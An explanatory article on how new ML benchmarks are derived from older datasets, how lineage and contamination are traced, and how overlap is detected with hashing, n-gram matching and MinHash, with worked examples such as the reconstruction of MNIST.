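# Tracing the ancestry of benchmarks built from older datasets

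## How new benchmarks are built from older ones

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Each example, or item, is a question, prompt, image or problem, usually with a reference answer. A benchmark is a dataset that researchers use as a standard test, together with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its illustration. The items in GSM8K are grade-school mathematics word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the reference answer, and the score stands in for the broader ability of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

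The classical way to run such a test is to split the data into a training set, which model builders may use however they like, and a test set of unseen examples, on which everyone compares models. Competition of this kind drove much of the field's progress, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. But large language models train on enormous crawls of the web, so whoever runs the test usually doesn't know which test items were in the training data.

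Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. Some may not remember the answers, but as a group they will beat students who saw nothing. Contamination undermines the generalization claim, that a score shows ability on items the model didn't train on. How new those items must be is debatable. Under the classical split, training and test items come from the same pool and can be very similar. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, argues for a stricter standard that no test item may be too similar to any training item.

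Many new benchmarks reuse items from older ones. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 42.6% took at least some items from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. The real share is probably higher, because the review left out benchmarks that only repackaged earlier ones. Reuse is also common in safety datasets and training data. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the safety datasets published in 2024 reused older data. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 83 popular training datasets, which produced a graph of 430 datasets. A derived dataset is one with some items taken or made from an earlier dataset, and its ancestors are all the earlier datasets it draws on, directly or indirectly.

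### Ways of making one dataset from another

The simplest way to build a new benchmark from an older one is to take a subset. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of its problems were unfair, some because hidden tests checked for something missing from the problem description. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. But taking a subset of public problems doesn't make them less likely to appear in training data. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

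Some new benchmarks merge older ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in 10 languages. Software converts each dataset to a common format, and a small language model then labels every item by subject, skill and cultural focus. BenchHub also records which dataset each item came from. Its makers warn that the collection may inherit contamination from its sources.

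Translation often adds a step to an already long chain of benchmarks. MMLU-Pro builds on MMLU, a set of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with harder questions and ten answer options instead of four. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends MMLU-Pro to 29 languages, including English. A language model translated each question, then critiqued and revised its translation. Other models checked for serious discrepancies, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages.

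Relabelling keeps an older dataset's questions but changes the reference answers. FOLIO and MALLS test whether a model can translate English sentences into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every dog barks". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items checked in each. Scoring the same state-of-the-art models against corrected answers raised their accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

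A new benchmark can also keep the answers of an older one and reword the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used a small OpenAI model to reword almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, five ways each, with the answer options in their original order. It then tested 34 models, which are old by now, on the reworded questions. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly.

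A similarly small edit can make an item much harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and had annotators change each one as little as possible while ensuring that the old solution method no longer worked. One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit directly between the other two. The answer becomes 1/36, because only two of the six possible seating orders put the second presenter in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered correctly in about half of 20 trials, and in some of the failures it solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12. Across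 the whole set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals and 78% on the altered versions. It scored 95% on a control set of edits that left the old method intact.

The loosest kind of derivation uses old items only as seeds for new ones. *BenchEvolver* (2026) does this with programming problems. A language model first alters an old problem's reference program so that the old algorithm no longer suffices, then writes a new problem statement and new tests for the altered program. The system checks the altered program against a simple brute-force solver, written by a separate model call from the statement alone. It keeps the problem only if target models fail on it more often than on the seed. The seeds came mainly from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which frontier models already averaged above 90%. On a new set of 91 problems, some evolved and some difficult originals, frontier models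 of the time scored between 27.5% and 62.6%.

Developers can also use older datasets to make training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, lists 7,924 training examples that the model's developers made by replacing all the numbers in problems from GSM8K's training set.

Datasets often combine several of these operations. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic, contains samples from 68 older datasets, translations from English, older language-processing datasets converted into prompts, and 16 entirely new datasets. Papers also divide these operations into different categories. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which classifies cultural benchmarks as original or derived, lists localisation and extension as separate operations.

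### Why people reuse items

One obvious reason to build a benchmark from an older one is cost. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) notes that original benchmarks of any complexity take a lot of time and money. Li and colleagues make a similar point about training data, where reuse lowers the cost of starting and makes it easier to grow. Reuse still costs money, though. Xuan and colleagues put the total cost of MMLU-ProX, including model testing, at close to $80,000, even though the questions already existed.

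Old benchmarks also contain a lot of useful material. In BenchHub's English collection, 65.1% of items fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. A test of tool use, for example, contains questions that require knowledge of historical basketball rosters. Searching old benchmarks for items on a neglected subject may be faster than writing new items.

Comparability is a better reason than cost to build a benchmark from an older one. Each language version of MMLU-ProX has the same 11,829 questions, so when a model scores up to 24.3 points lower in one language than in another, harder questions can't be the explanation, although a worse translation could be. Lunardi and colleagues could attribute the drop in scores to wording only because each reworded question had a known original. The control set in MATH-Perturb works in the same way. None of these comparisons would be possible with unrelated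 questions.

Some new benchmarks are repaired versions of older ones. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, many of which have ambiguous statements or wrong answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the repaired version. Repairing the benchmark instead of discarding it kept the good questions and the link to earlier results.

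Even so, Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to prefer new data, and contamination is only one of their reasons. Old items are also shaped by the purpose they were first written for. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses them will not test how well a model handles large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

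### A worked example

Suppose that Archive S holds 1,000 questions from an old competition. Two benchmarks and a training set then come into being:

| Dataset | Items | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Archive S | 1,000 | original collection |
| Benchmark A | 500 | taken from S unchanged |
| Benchmark B | 500 | 200 items of A, reworded, plus 300 new ones |
| Training set T | 400 | drawn at random from S |

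The documentation of T mentions S and never mentions A or B. Its makers may not know that either benchmark exists.

A random draw of 400 from 1,000 gives every question in S a 40% chance of landing in T. Benchmark A has 500 questions from S, so T should contain about 500 × 0.4 = 200 of them, or 40% of A. Benchmark B has 200 items whose originals are in S, and T should contain about 200 × 0.4 = 80 of those originals. That is 16% of B, since its 300 new items have no original in S. These counts vary little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 8 questions for A and 6 for B, so a draw that includes nothing from A or nothing from B is practically impossible.

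A model that correctly answers half of all unfamiliar questions, and every question whose original it trained on, would score 70% on A and 58% on B, although its accuracy on new questions is 50%. On A, it would get 200 right from memory and half of the other 300, for a total of 350 out of 500. On B, it would get 80 from memory and half of the other 420, for a total of 290. The figure for B assumes that the model still recalls every answer after the rewording. If it recalled none of them, it would score the correct 50%. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between.

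### Where hidden kinship can mislead

T and A are an example of related training and test data. The makers of T can truthfully say that they never used A, and a reader who trusts them will take 70% as evidence of generalization. Real training sets have the same problem. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traces Big-Math, a training set, directly to Omni-MATH, a benchmark. Li and colleagues found 37.95% of Omni-MATH in another training set, whose makers had not added it themselves but had used older sources that contained it. The effect on a score can be large, at least for weak models. Huang and colleagues found that MetaMath-13B, an older model specialized in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5% of those from its test set. After small edits that did not change the method of solution, it solved between 7% and 8% of both, which suggests that it had memorized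 training problems. The much stronger o1-mini showed no such gap on the original problems.

Development data are the items on which builders compare versions of a model, or of a prompt, before the final test. They can inflate a test score even if the model never trains on them. If a team tries fifty prompts on A, keeps the best one and reports its score on B, then 200 of B's items are rewordings of questions that helped to pick the prompt, and some of the apparent skill will be a good fit to those questions. Bean and colleagues see something similar across whole fields, where years of competition on one benchmark favour methods that happen to suit it. Such links are easy to overlook in derived datasets. *RoParQ* (2025) rewords questions from MMLU and other benchmarks and splits the result into new training, validation and test portions. A team that tuned its model on MMLU and then reported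 a score on the new test portion would be testing on questions related to its development data.

Two benchmarks can also share questions, which matters even when the training data contain no test questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) presents a relabelled set of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. The set shares 100 items with MMLU-Redux, an earlier relabelling by 14 experts, and the two sets of corrected answers agree on 99 of them. The overlap is a valuable check on the answers because two groups judged the same questions, but a model's good score on those 100 items is still one result, even if both benchmarks include it. Benchmarks A and B overlap in the same way on 200 questions, so anyone who cites high scores on both as separate confirmations is counting those questions twice.

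## What counts as descent from an older dataset

Dataset D descends from dataset E if a person or a program produced items of D from items of E by an operation that one can name, such as copying, translating or rewording. In the worked example, Benchmark B descends from Benchmark A because B's makers reworded 200 of A's questions. A new benchmark doesn't descend from an older one if it takes only the older one's subject, scoring rule or whole idea.

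The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) uses a broader definition in PROV, its standard for recording where documents and data come from. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes the standard's data model as independent of any subject area. PROV's definition of derivation, which LinkML's *Class: Derivation* reproduces, includes "the construction of a new entity based on a pre-existing entity". Under that wording, a benchmark that borrowed only the format of an older one might count as derived from it. The PROV working group had trouble settling on a definition, and W3C's *ConceptDerivation*, an archived wiki page, lists seven proposals.

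### The lineage graph

A lineage graph has datasets as its nodes, and each edge runs from a source to what someone made from it. For each edge, Li and colleagues record the source, the type of operation, their confidence in the link and the text that supports it. They leave out datasets that the documentation merely mentions, for example as a comparison. To reason about overlap, one also needs to know how many items passed along the edge. For the worked example, the edges look like this:

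| Edge | Operation | Share of the new dataset | Share of the old dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → A | selection, unchanged | 100% | 50% |
| A → B | rewording | 40% | 40% |
| S → T | random draw, unchanged | 100% | 40% |

These shares don't always multiply along a path. Suppose a later benchmark, C, takes 250 of its 500 items from B, which has 200 items made from A and 300 new ones. If the makers of C drew at random, they would get about 250 × 0.4 = 100 items that go back to A, or 20% of C. But if they chose the items by hand, the number could be anything from 0 to 200. If it were 0, the graph would still have a path from A to C, so A would formally be an ancestor of C even though nothing in C came from A. A path is therefore a reason to compare the items themselves, which is the only way to tell whether C contains anything from A.

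A dataset's immediate predecessor is often different from its atomic source, which *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the original point of collection or construction, such as a book, a website or a competition. B's predecessor is A, but the questions B took from A originally came from Archive S.

One item can have two atomic sources. The *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, gives mathematics competitions as the origin of MATH. But in a takedown notice, the education company Art of Problem Solving (2025) reported that over 10,000 of MATH's 12,500 problems had a text similarity score of 95 or above when compared with problems on its learning platform, Alcumus. Some Alcumus problems come from competitions and others from the company's staff, but the company says its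 staff wrote all the solutions. For example, a MATH problem about the area of a circular fountain comes from a 2005 competition, while its solution comes from a curriculum developer at the company. If that is right, the source of the question is the competition and the source of the solution is Alcumus.

### Relations that look like descent

Descent is a relation between datasets, whereas contamination concerns a model's training data. B descends from A even if nobody trains a model on either. Training on T contaminates a model's score on A, although neither T nor A descends from the other.

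T and A are siblings, because both are samples of Archive S. The overlap between two such samples depends on the size of the source. T and A share about 200 questions because S has only 1,000. If S had a million, samples of 400 and 500 would share 0.2 questions on average. They would still have a similar mix of topics and any recurring flaws in how the questions were written.

Duplicates can also arise by coincidence, since two teachers who have never met may both ask for the sum of the first 100 whole numbers. A model that has seen one of these questions can answer the other just as easily, so coincidental duplicates matter for contamination, but they aren't evidence of ancestry. Shared mistakes are better evidence. Independent authors will agree on the correct answer, 5,050, but an identical and unusual wrong answer suggests copying.

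Sharing a format with an older dataset doesn't count as descent. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) sorts the relatives of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, into datasets with the same original source, those made by transforming MNIST images, and those that only use the same format so that researchers can easily swap them in. EMNIST, which adds letters, draws on the same source as MNIST, so it is a sibling. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, so it isn't a relative by the definition used here.

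### Hard cases

The table shows what a new dataset inherits in five less obvious cases, assuming its makers worked through the entire old one.

| Case | Wording or image | Answer | Label errors | Topic mix | Annotators' habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | meaning only | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Only the numbers changed | yes | no | errors of method | yes | yes |
| New labels on old images | yes | no | usually not | yes | choice of images |
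| Fresh sample by the old recipe | no | no | similar kinds at most | roughly | partly |
| Items from a model that memorized the benchmark | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | possibly | possibly |

A translation clearly descends from the original. If a reference answer in MMLU-Pro is wrong, it will be wrong in all 29 languages of MMLU-ProX unless someone notices. Patterns such as the correct option being the longest will mostly survive too, and the translator may add new errors.

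A problem with only its numbers changed is also a descendant, even though its answer is new. For example, a question might ask how long a 240-litre tank takes to empty at 8 litres a minute, with the answer 30 minutes. Changing the numbers to 350 and 7 makes the answer 50, so having memorized "30" no longer helps a model, but having memorized the method still does. Mistakes in the method also carry over. If the original question said the tank was half full but the answer was calculated for a full tank, a program that recalculates the answer with the same formula will repeat the mistake.

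A dataset that puts new labels on old images descends from the older dataset, but only through the images. *UMDFaces* (2016) gives the example of CelebA, whose makers added five facial landmarks and forty yes-or-no attributes to the 202,599 images of CelebFaces+. The two datasets have different answers when used as tests, but a model trained on CelebFaces+ has already seen every image in CelebA. The edge between them should therefore record that only the images were reused. Errors in the old labels don't carry over unless the new annotators could see those labels and trusted them.

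A new sample collected by an old benchmark's method doesn't descend from that benchmark, because its items weren't made from the old ones. If both samples come from the same source, they are siblings. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets of this kind for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They could not fully establish that the new images were as easy as the old ones, which is a general problem with repeating a method years later. YouTube Faces, a video dataset described in *UMDFaces*, is a borderline case. All 1,595 people in it also appear in an older photo collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), but the videos are new. A test on new people would have to treat the two datasets as related.

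The hardest case is a language model that memorized an old benchmark and then writes items for a new one. The model's users may never have seen the old benchmark, and no document will mention it. If the model reproduces an old question, the new item is a copy and should count as a descendant. This is plausible, since OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. If the old questions only influenced the model's topics or phrasing, no specific operation connects the two benchmarks, and there is usually no way to identify a parent. Counting such influence as descent would make nearly every machine-written dataset a descendant of everything in the model's training data.

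### Descent after several rewrites

The W3C group also disagreed about whether derivation passes down a chain. Simon Miles objected in 2011 that quotation, a kind of derivation, does not, because C can quote B and B can quote A without C containing any quotation from A. Graham Klyne gave the GPL, a software licence, as an example where derivation does pass down. If program C includes parts of B and B includes parts of A, A's licence terms also bind C, even when none of A's code is left in C.

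A benchmark item keeps some properties of its source through every revision but can lose others. A question from a 2005 competition still came from that competition after ten rewrites, but its original wording may be gone. If one person translates a word problem into Korean, another changes its numbers, and a third translates it back into English, the wording and answer change while the method of solution and the topic remain. Careful relabelling removes old errors, and a benchmark that selects only the geometry questions loses the original mix of topics.

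It seems best to treat an item's descent as transitive, keep a list of the operations applied at each step, and check separately whether each property survived them. Chains of derived datasets are common in mathematics. Eurus-2-RL-Data, a training set, contains multiple-choice questions from an older collection that its makers converted into open-ended ones, and according to Huang, Liu and colleagues, many later datasets include the converted questions. In Li and colleagues' graph, mathematics datasets have an average depth of 2.92, against 1.05 for general-purpose ones.

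Under this rule, almost all datasets eventually count as related. Huang, Liu and colleagues traced 1.45 million training problems to 20 atomic sources, so a common ancestor for two mathematics datasets is not very informative by itself. The share of items inherited and the operations applied to them matter more.

### How MNIST's ancestry came to light

MNIST was made in 1994 from handwriting collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the exact procedure was lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to trace every MNIST digit to its NIST original.

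In the NIST collection, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder. MNIST's creators wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they put the digits of 250 students in each and added employees' digits until each set had 60,000. They then shrank and centred the images. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, and the other 50,000 were lost.

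A 1994 description gives enough detail to repeat the selection of MNIST's digits, although Yadav and Bottou ended up with one zero too many and one eight too few. It gives much less detail about the image processing, for which they started from a resampling routine they knew from an old codebase. Their first version behaved very much like MNIST in experiments, but they couldn't reliably match individual images because many handwritten digits look alike.

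Yadav and Bottou began by comparing extreme cases. The lightest zero in the new training set matched the lightest zero in MNIST, and they used the grey pixels at its edges to adjust the centring and resampling. They could then pair up the two training sets with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance between images. The worst pairs revealed remaining cropping mistakes, and each correction improved the next round of matching. The extra zero in the new training set turned out to be a duplicate that MNIST's creators had removed.

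The final reconstruction of MNIST is called QMNIST. In its training set, 147 of the 60,000 images are shifted by one pixel from the originals. Apart from these shifts, no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The reconstruction procedure had been adjusted using only training images, so the test images served as an independent check.

Recovering MNIST's ancestry also showed that only 48 employees wrote 4,999 of the 10,000 official test digits, and that a rounding error puts the average digit half a pixel off centre. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test, so anyone who makes new digits for use with MNIST has to reproduce the error.

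With the lost digits rebuilt, Yadav and Bottou could check whether 25 years of competition on the same 10,000 images had made results look too good. These are the error rates, in percent, of models trained on the original MNIST training set:

| Model | Official test digits | Same digits, rebuilt | 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.80 |
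| Simple neural network | 1.61 | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The first two columns agree almost perfectly, so the reconstruction is good enough to stand in for the original. Every model does somewhat worse on the lost digits. Yadav and Bottou favour repeated use of the test set as the explanation, though it may not be the only one, given how few employees wrote half of the official test. The ranking of models barely changes, and the best model on the official digits is also the best on the lost ones.

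Rankings remain reliable longer than scores because every model is tested on the same images. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170, with 40 images that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. The difference of 30 is more than four times √(40 + 10) ≈ 7.1, the standard deviation expected by chance. Even as one of 4,545 such comparisons, it would be significant at the 95% level. The error rates become uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments, the corrected confidence interval for the first classifier's error rate is about 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

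### Descendants of withdrawn datasets

The reconstruction was possible because NIST's collection remained available. When the makers of a dataset withdraw it, its descendants usually stay in circulation. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of images of people (LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC) or their derivatives. They found 35 derived datasets, 20 of them from LFW. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had taken them down in 2019, after criticism of how they collected and used the images.

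Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still offered its images. For MS-Celeb-1M, they found five such datasets, as well as copies of the original. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. These counts are lower bounds because the researchers had no systematic way to find every derivative. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after the takedown, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

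A derivative can easily become more popular than its parent. DukeMTMC consisted of video for tracking people across several cameras. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images cropped from that video for recognizing the same person again, much more. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the existing annotations.

More recent evidence on these datasets is limited. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. Use may have declined, but the later count relied on web searches for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that use a derivative without mentioning the parent.

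When a dataset is withdrawn, whether its descendants should be withdrawn too depends on what they inherited. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) points out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in use after the creators of their parent, Tiny Images, withdrew it in 2020. Critics had objected to offensive labels and to the lack of consent from the people pictured. CIFAR-10 has its own labels, for classes such as aeroplanes and frogs, so the first objection largely doesn't apply to it. The second still applies to any images of people, though CIFAR-10 probably contains few.

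Datasets derived from the language-model benchmark MATH stayed in use after Hugging Face disabled its page in January 2025, following a notice from Art of Problem Solving. Art of Problem Solving had also asked Hugging Face to remove datasets that were derived from MATH under other names and didn't cite it, if there was a way to find them. Inspect Evals' *MATH*, a test in a UK government collection, switched to a derived copy called MATH-lighteval. In 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues still used MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, to choose between versions of their models.

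Users often don't learn that a dataset has been withdrawn, or why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there is no standard process for withdrawal and that creators often give no explanation. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that in July 2026 the data repository Kaggle removed images that researchers had used to train stroke detectors. The statistician Adrian Barnett had used a reverse image search to trace four of the photos to a dental journal, and many of the pictures in the dataset showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. Kaggle acted only after the journal complained about copyright. The dataset's page now shows an error message that doesn't explain the removal. At least two papers published in 2026 used the dataset.

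## Kinds of overlap and how each is detected

Two datasets that share an ancestor are worth comparing item by item, but the number of matches depends on what counts as a match. There are four levels of overlap. Suppose an old benchmark contains the question "A tank holds 240 litres. How long does it take to empty at 8 litres a minute?"

| Level | What the other dataset might contain | Cheapest method that can find it |
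|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | the same words, perhaps with different spacing or capitals | hashing |
| Near-duplicate | the same question with "drain" instead of "empty" | n-grams or MinHash |
| Equivalent in meaning | a thorough rewording, or a French translation | embeddings and a judge |
| Shared source only | a question about triangles from the same exam paper | none that compares texts |

Researchers disagree about whether two questions overlap when only the numbers differ. If the tank holds 350 litres and empties at 7 litres a minute, most of the text is the same but the answer is different, so the two questions aren't equivalent. If a detector flags such a pair, *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) counts a false alarm, while *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) counts a success.

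Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define equivalence broadly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. For example, one of their test items asks for a program that checks whether two lists share an element, and its duplicate in the training data asks for a list of all the shared elements. A detector's measured error rate depends heavily on which definition the testers chose.

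### Jaccard similarity and containment

Two numbers describe how much two sets X and Y overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in the union. Containment is the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set:

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

C = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

If someone makes a new benchmark from 100 items of a 10,000-item dataset, the two have a Jaccard similarity of 100/10,000 = 0.01 and a containment of 100/100 = 1. They look almost unrelated by Jaccard similarity, but containment shows that the new benchmark lies entirely inside the older dataset.

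In the worked example, training set T has 400 items, Benchmark A has 500, and they share about 200. Their Jaccard similarity is 200/700 ≈ 0.29, and the containment of T in A is 200/400 = 0.5. The share of the test set that also appears in the training set, here 200/500 = 40%, is more useful for assessing contamination.

All of these numbers depend on which level of overlap is counted. T and Benchmark B have no exact copies in common, so their containment is 0 if only exact copies count. If rewordings also count, they share about 80 items and their containment is about 80/400 = 0.2.

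### Exact copies: normalizing and hashing

To find exact copies, a program first normalizes each item by removing differences that don't matter, such as capitals and extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and checks whether any item in the other dataset has the same hash. This is fast even for huge datasets because each item needs only one lookup. But a normal hash function such as MD5 gives a completely different fingerprint after even a small edit. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) contrasts such functions with approximate hashes like MinHash, which change only slightly when the text does.

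How much to normalize is a matter of judgement. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a model that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Before comparing the model's training data with benchmarks, its developers strip out comments and proofs and give each theorem a neutral name, so that renaming a theorem can't hide a copy. Because short, generic statements could match by coincidence, their program automatically confirms a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens (words, word pieces or symbols) and 80 characters.

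Exact matching produces very few false alarms but misses much of the overlap. On 13,197 real prompts from chatbot users, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports 5.81% duplicates with exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash. In the worked example, exact matching finds all of the roughly 200 questions shared by T and A, because both datasets took them unchanged from Archive S. It finds no overlap between T and B, although T contains the originals of about 80 of B's questions.

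### Near-duplicates: n-gram matching

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. A program can index all the n-grams in the test items and look up each n-gram of the training data in that index. It can score a test item by the share of its n-grams that also appear in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) computes this share for runs of 50 characters and calls an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

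A smaller n catches more edited copies but also matches more stock phrases. The tank question has 17 words, so it contains ten 8-word runs and five 13-word runs. Changing its two numbers leaves two of the 8-word runs intact and none of the 13-word runs. A search with n = 13 would therefore find no match with the original, while a search with n = 8 would find a weak one.

Researchers have never agreed on how long a matching run of text must be to count as overlap. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, list 13-grams, 50-character runs and whole strings among the rules in use at the time. Spiesberger and colleagues found n-gram lengths between 10 and 20 in the reports on well-known models. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that two prominent older analyses, of GPT-3's training data and of the web corpus C4, aren't directly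 comparable because they used different run lengths and normalization.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, refines the basic method by finding matching runs of 8 tokens and extending each match token by token. The score gives extra weight to rare n-grams, and the test is stricter for short items. The program also splits each benchmark item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, and gives a lower score to documents in which only the question appears than to those that also contain the other parts.

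Stock phrases and templates cause many false alarms. In the instruction-following data for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open multimodal model, most flagged samples merely had an instruction format similar to one in the benchmark IFEval. In the image data, nearly every match was false because so many prompts came from templates, so the developers concluded that one has to compare the images themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) searched for 8-grams and found 405 overlapping pairs of training and test tasks. A review of 190 candidate pairs, from this search and others, found no contamination.

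N-gram matching can sometimes find translations, mainly in mathematics, where the formulas stay the same. *Apertus* (2025) reports hundreds of translated benchmark problems found with 8-grams, including an English training sample that matched an Urdu test question. For the later Apertus 1.5, 9,114 samples were flagged in one multilingual training set, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about 71% were real translations of benchmark items.

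A translated question without formulas may share no n-gram with the original, so n-gram matching can miss it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) shows that such overlap can still raise scores, since models trained on Arabic versions of benchmark questions improved on the English originals. One remedy is to search before translating. The English documents used for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, were checked before translation, when ordinary matching could still work.

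### Near-duplicates: MinHash

Comparing every pair of items is impractical for large datasets, since a million items form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing finds likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair.

The first step is to turn each text into a set of shingles, which are its distinct n-grams. The similarity s of two texts is the Jaccard similarity of their shingle sets. With 3-word shingles, the tank question and its version with new numbers each have 15 shingles and share 9, so s = 9/21 ≈ 0.43.

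The second step is to assign every shingle a random-looking number with a hash function and keep only the smallest number for each text, called its MinHash value. The chance that two texts have the same MinHash value is exactly s, ignoring the tiny chance that two different shingles get the same number.

The two versions of the tank question contain 21 distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the shingle with the smallest number is one of the 9 shared ones, it is the smallest in both texts, so their MinHash values agree. If it occurs in only one text, that text has the smaller value, so they disagree. The chance of agreement is therefore 9/21. In general, it is the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the union, which is the Jaccard similarity.

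A single MinHash value gives very little information, so the program repeats the step with many hash functions. The share of values that agree estimates s. With 112 hash functions and s = 0.8, the estimate's standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 112) ≈ 0.04.

The third step is locality-sensitive hashing. The program divides each text's list of MinHash values into b bands of r values each. Two texts become a candidate pair if all their values match in at least one band. To find these pairs, the program sorts texts into buckets by the contents of each band, so it never has to compare texts that share no bucket.

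The chance of a match follows directly:

- All r values in a given band agree with probability sʳ.
- At least one value in that band disagrees with probability 1 − sʳ.
- This happens in all b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
- So at least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With r = 5 and b = 20, the formula gives about 0.9996 for texts with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.05 for texts with a similarity of 0.3. The other two settings in this table come from real training corpora, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) and *MegaMath* (2025).

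| Similarity s | r = 5, b = 20 | *Mix, MinHash, and Match*: r = 8, b = 14 | *MegaMath*: r = 10, b = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 0.99 |

The test becomes stricter with more values per band and more lenient with more bands. Since even unrelated texts occasionally land in the same bucket, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* compares all 112 values for each candidate pair and keeps the pair only if the estimated similarity is above 0.8. With r = 5 and b = 20, the two tank questions would have about a 25% chance of becoming candidates, and would then almost certainly fail such a check.

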